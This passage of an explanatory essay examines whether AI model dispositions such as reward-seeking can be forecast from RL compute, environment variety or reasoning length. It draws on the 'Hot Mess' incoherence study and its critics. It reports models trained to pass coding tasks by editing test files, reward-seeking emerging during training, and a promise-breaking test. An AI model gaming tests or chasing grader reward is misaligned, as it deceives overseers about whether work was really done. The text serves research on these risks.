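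The nearest existing comparison uses two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points on one coding style. In Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Learning to edit test files probably adds little to a capability score, so the first result suggests that reward-seeking can grow without much gain in capability. But this is a guess without capability scores from before and after training. The two results also suggest that the same kind of training can affect models very differently, just as similarly capable models from different developers differ in how often they deceive.

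### Which traits reinforcement learning makes more common

If capability is not enough, the obvious alternative is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Whether it can work depends on why a trait becomes more common during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology to answer this. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$\text{change in } T = \text{Cov}(w, s),$$

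where $s$ is 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the rest, $T$ is the trait's average rate, and $w$ is the factor by which a training step multiplies a response's probability. A trait spreads if the responses that have it tend to earn more reward, even if the trait itself contributes nothing to the reward. In a simulation that varied how common a trait was and how closely it went with quality, the equation tracked the trait's rate very well. When no response had the trait, its rate could not change at all.

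For a yes-or-no trait, the equation implies that each step multiplies the odds of the trait by $w_1/w_0$, the ratio of the average factors for responses with and without it. If this ratio stays constant, the log-odds rise in a straight line with the number of steps, which gives the usual sigmoid. The starting rate then matters enormously. Suppose that a run multiplies the odds by 1,000 in total:

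| Rate before reinforcement learning | Rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 |

All four rows could have used the same compute. Before training, a test of 1,000 responses would be very unlikely to distinguish the last two rows, because a trait with a rate of 0.001% would have only a 1% chance of appearing in the test. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a blog post from the research group Geodesic, also uses a simple model to argue that the starting checkpoint shapes what reinforcement learning amplifies.

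Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

The blog post *Physics of RL* hypothesises that training on more varied reinforcement learning tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

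To see why this is plausible, suppose a run has 100,000 attempts spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in at most 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, that falls to 100. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 100,000 attempts in both cases, so its advantage over such tricks grows with the number of environments.

*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with a toy model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for that reasoning to dominate by the end. The variety required roughly follows a power law in the starting rate. No one has shown that real training runs follow this law.

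Two runs with equal reinforcement-learning compute could therefore produce quite different dispositions. A forecaster would need at least the trait's starting rate, how strongly it correlates with reward, and some measure of how varied the environments are. Past runs may not reveal the problem if developers added environments whenever they added compute, because a fit against compute would then include the effect of variety. The fit would fail for a developer who used much more compute on the same environments.

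### Reasoning length and inconsistent errors

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at length before answering, so a forecaster could put the length of reasoning on the horizontal axis. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used it to study whether models fail consistently or erratically. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

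$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. *Incoherence* here means variance's share of the total error. It is low for a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal and high for one that fails differently each time.

Here is the calculation with the Brier score, one of the three measures of error they tried, for an invented question whose correct answer is A:

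| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Half A, half B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The last model is the best and also the most incoherent. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from one of the two kinds of error, so it can rise whether both kinds fall or both grow.

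Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. When they sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, incoherence rose with reasoning length in every case. On the science questions, the trend was nearly the same for every size of Qwen3, although the larger models scored better. The slope differed between model families, so a fit of incoherence against reasoning length seems to transfer across sizes but not across developers.

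Models also reason longer on harder questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the sorted results therefore don't settle whether the hot mess paper's conclusion is right. A second comparison in the hot mess paper partly addresses this. For each question, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although accuracy was similar. Difficulty can't explain the difference, because both groups answered the same questions. The comparison still doesn't show that length causes incoherence, since an attempt may run long because the model has already gone wrong.

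When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The reasoning length a user sets and the length a model actually uses can therefore have opposite relations to the same behaviour. A forecaster can know the budget in advance, but the stronger trend is with the length actually used, which is known only after the model answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* also shows that a larger budget doesn't help on every task.

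Model size had no consistent effect. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were less incoherent on easy exam questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. If the squared bias falls as $N^{-a}$ and the variance as $N^{-b}$, then

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{1}{1 + k\,N^{\,b-a}},$$

where $k$ is a constant. This approaches 100% for very large models if $a$ is greater than $b$, and 0 if $b$ is greater than $a$. When the exponents are close, a small error in either can reverse the forecast.

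*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the “Hot Mess” paper, replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that incoherence rises with intelligence in two of three settings. However, one of those two is a survey of how people rank the intelligence and coherence of AI models, humans, other beings and organisations, and the other uses small networks that Hägele and colleagues trained to imitate an optimisation algorithm. Only the third, the Qwen3 experiment, measures ordinary language models, and its result is mixed. The critics are right about size, but the evidence on length is much stronger.

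Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail mostly in erratic ways, which seems to conflict with the o3 results. If we treat the promise-breaking test as one task repeated many times, with keeping the promise as the correct answer, incoherence is the share of promises kept. When the fine-tuning documents described a grader that rewards completion, that share fell from 60% at the early checkpoint to 13% at the late one, so the failures became more consistent. The two findings are compatible because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which they thought developers had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that bias would come to dominate where the reward itself is wrong. A trend in incoherence from their tasks therefore shouldn't be extended to models whose graders reward the wrong behaviour.
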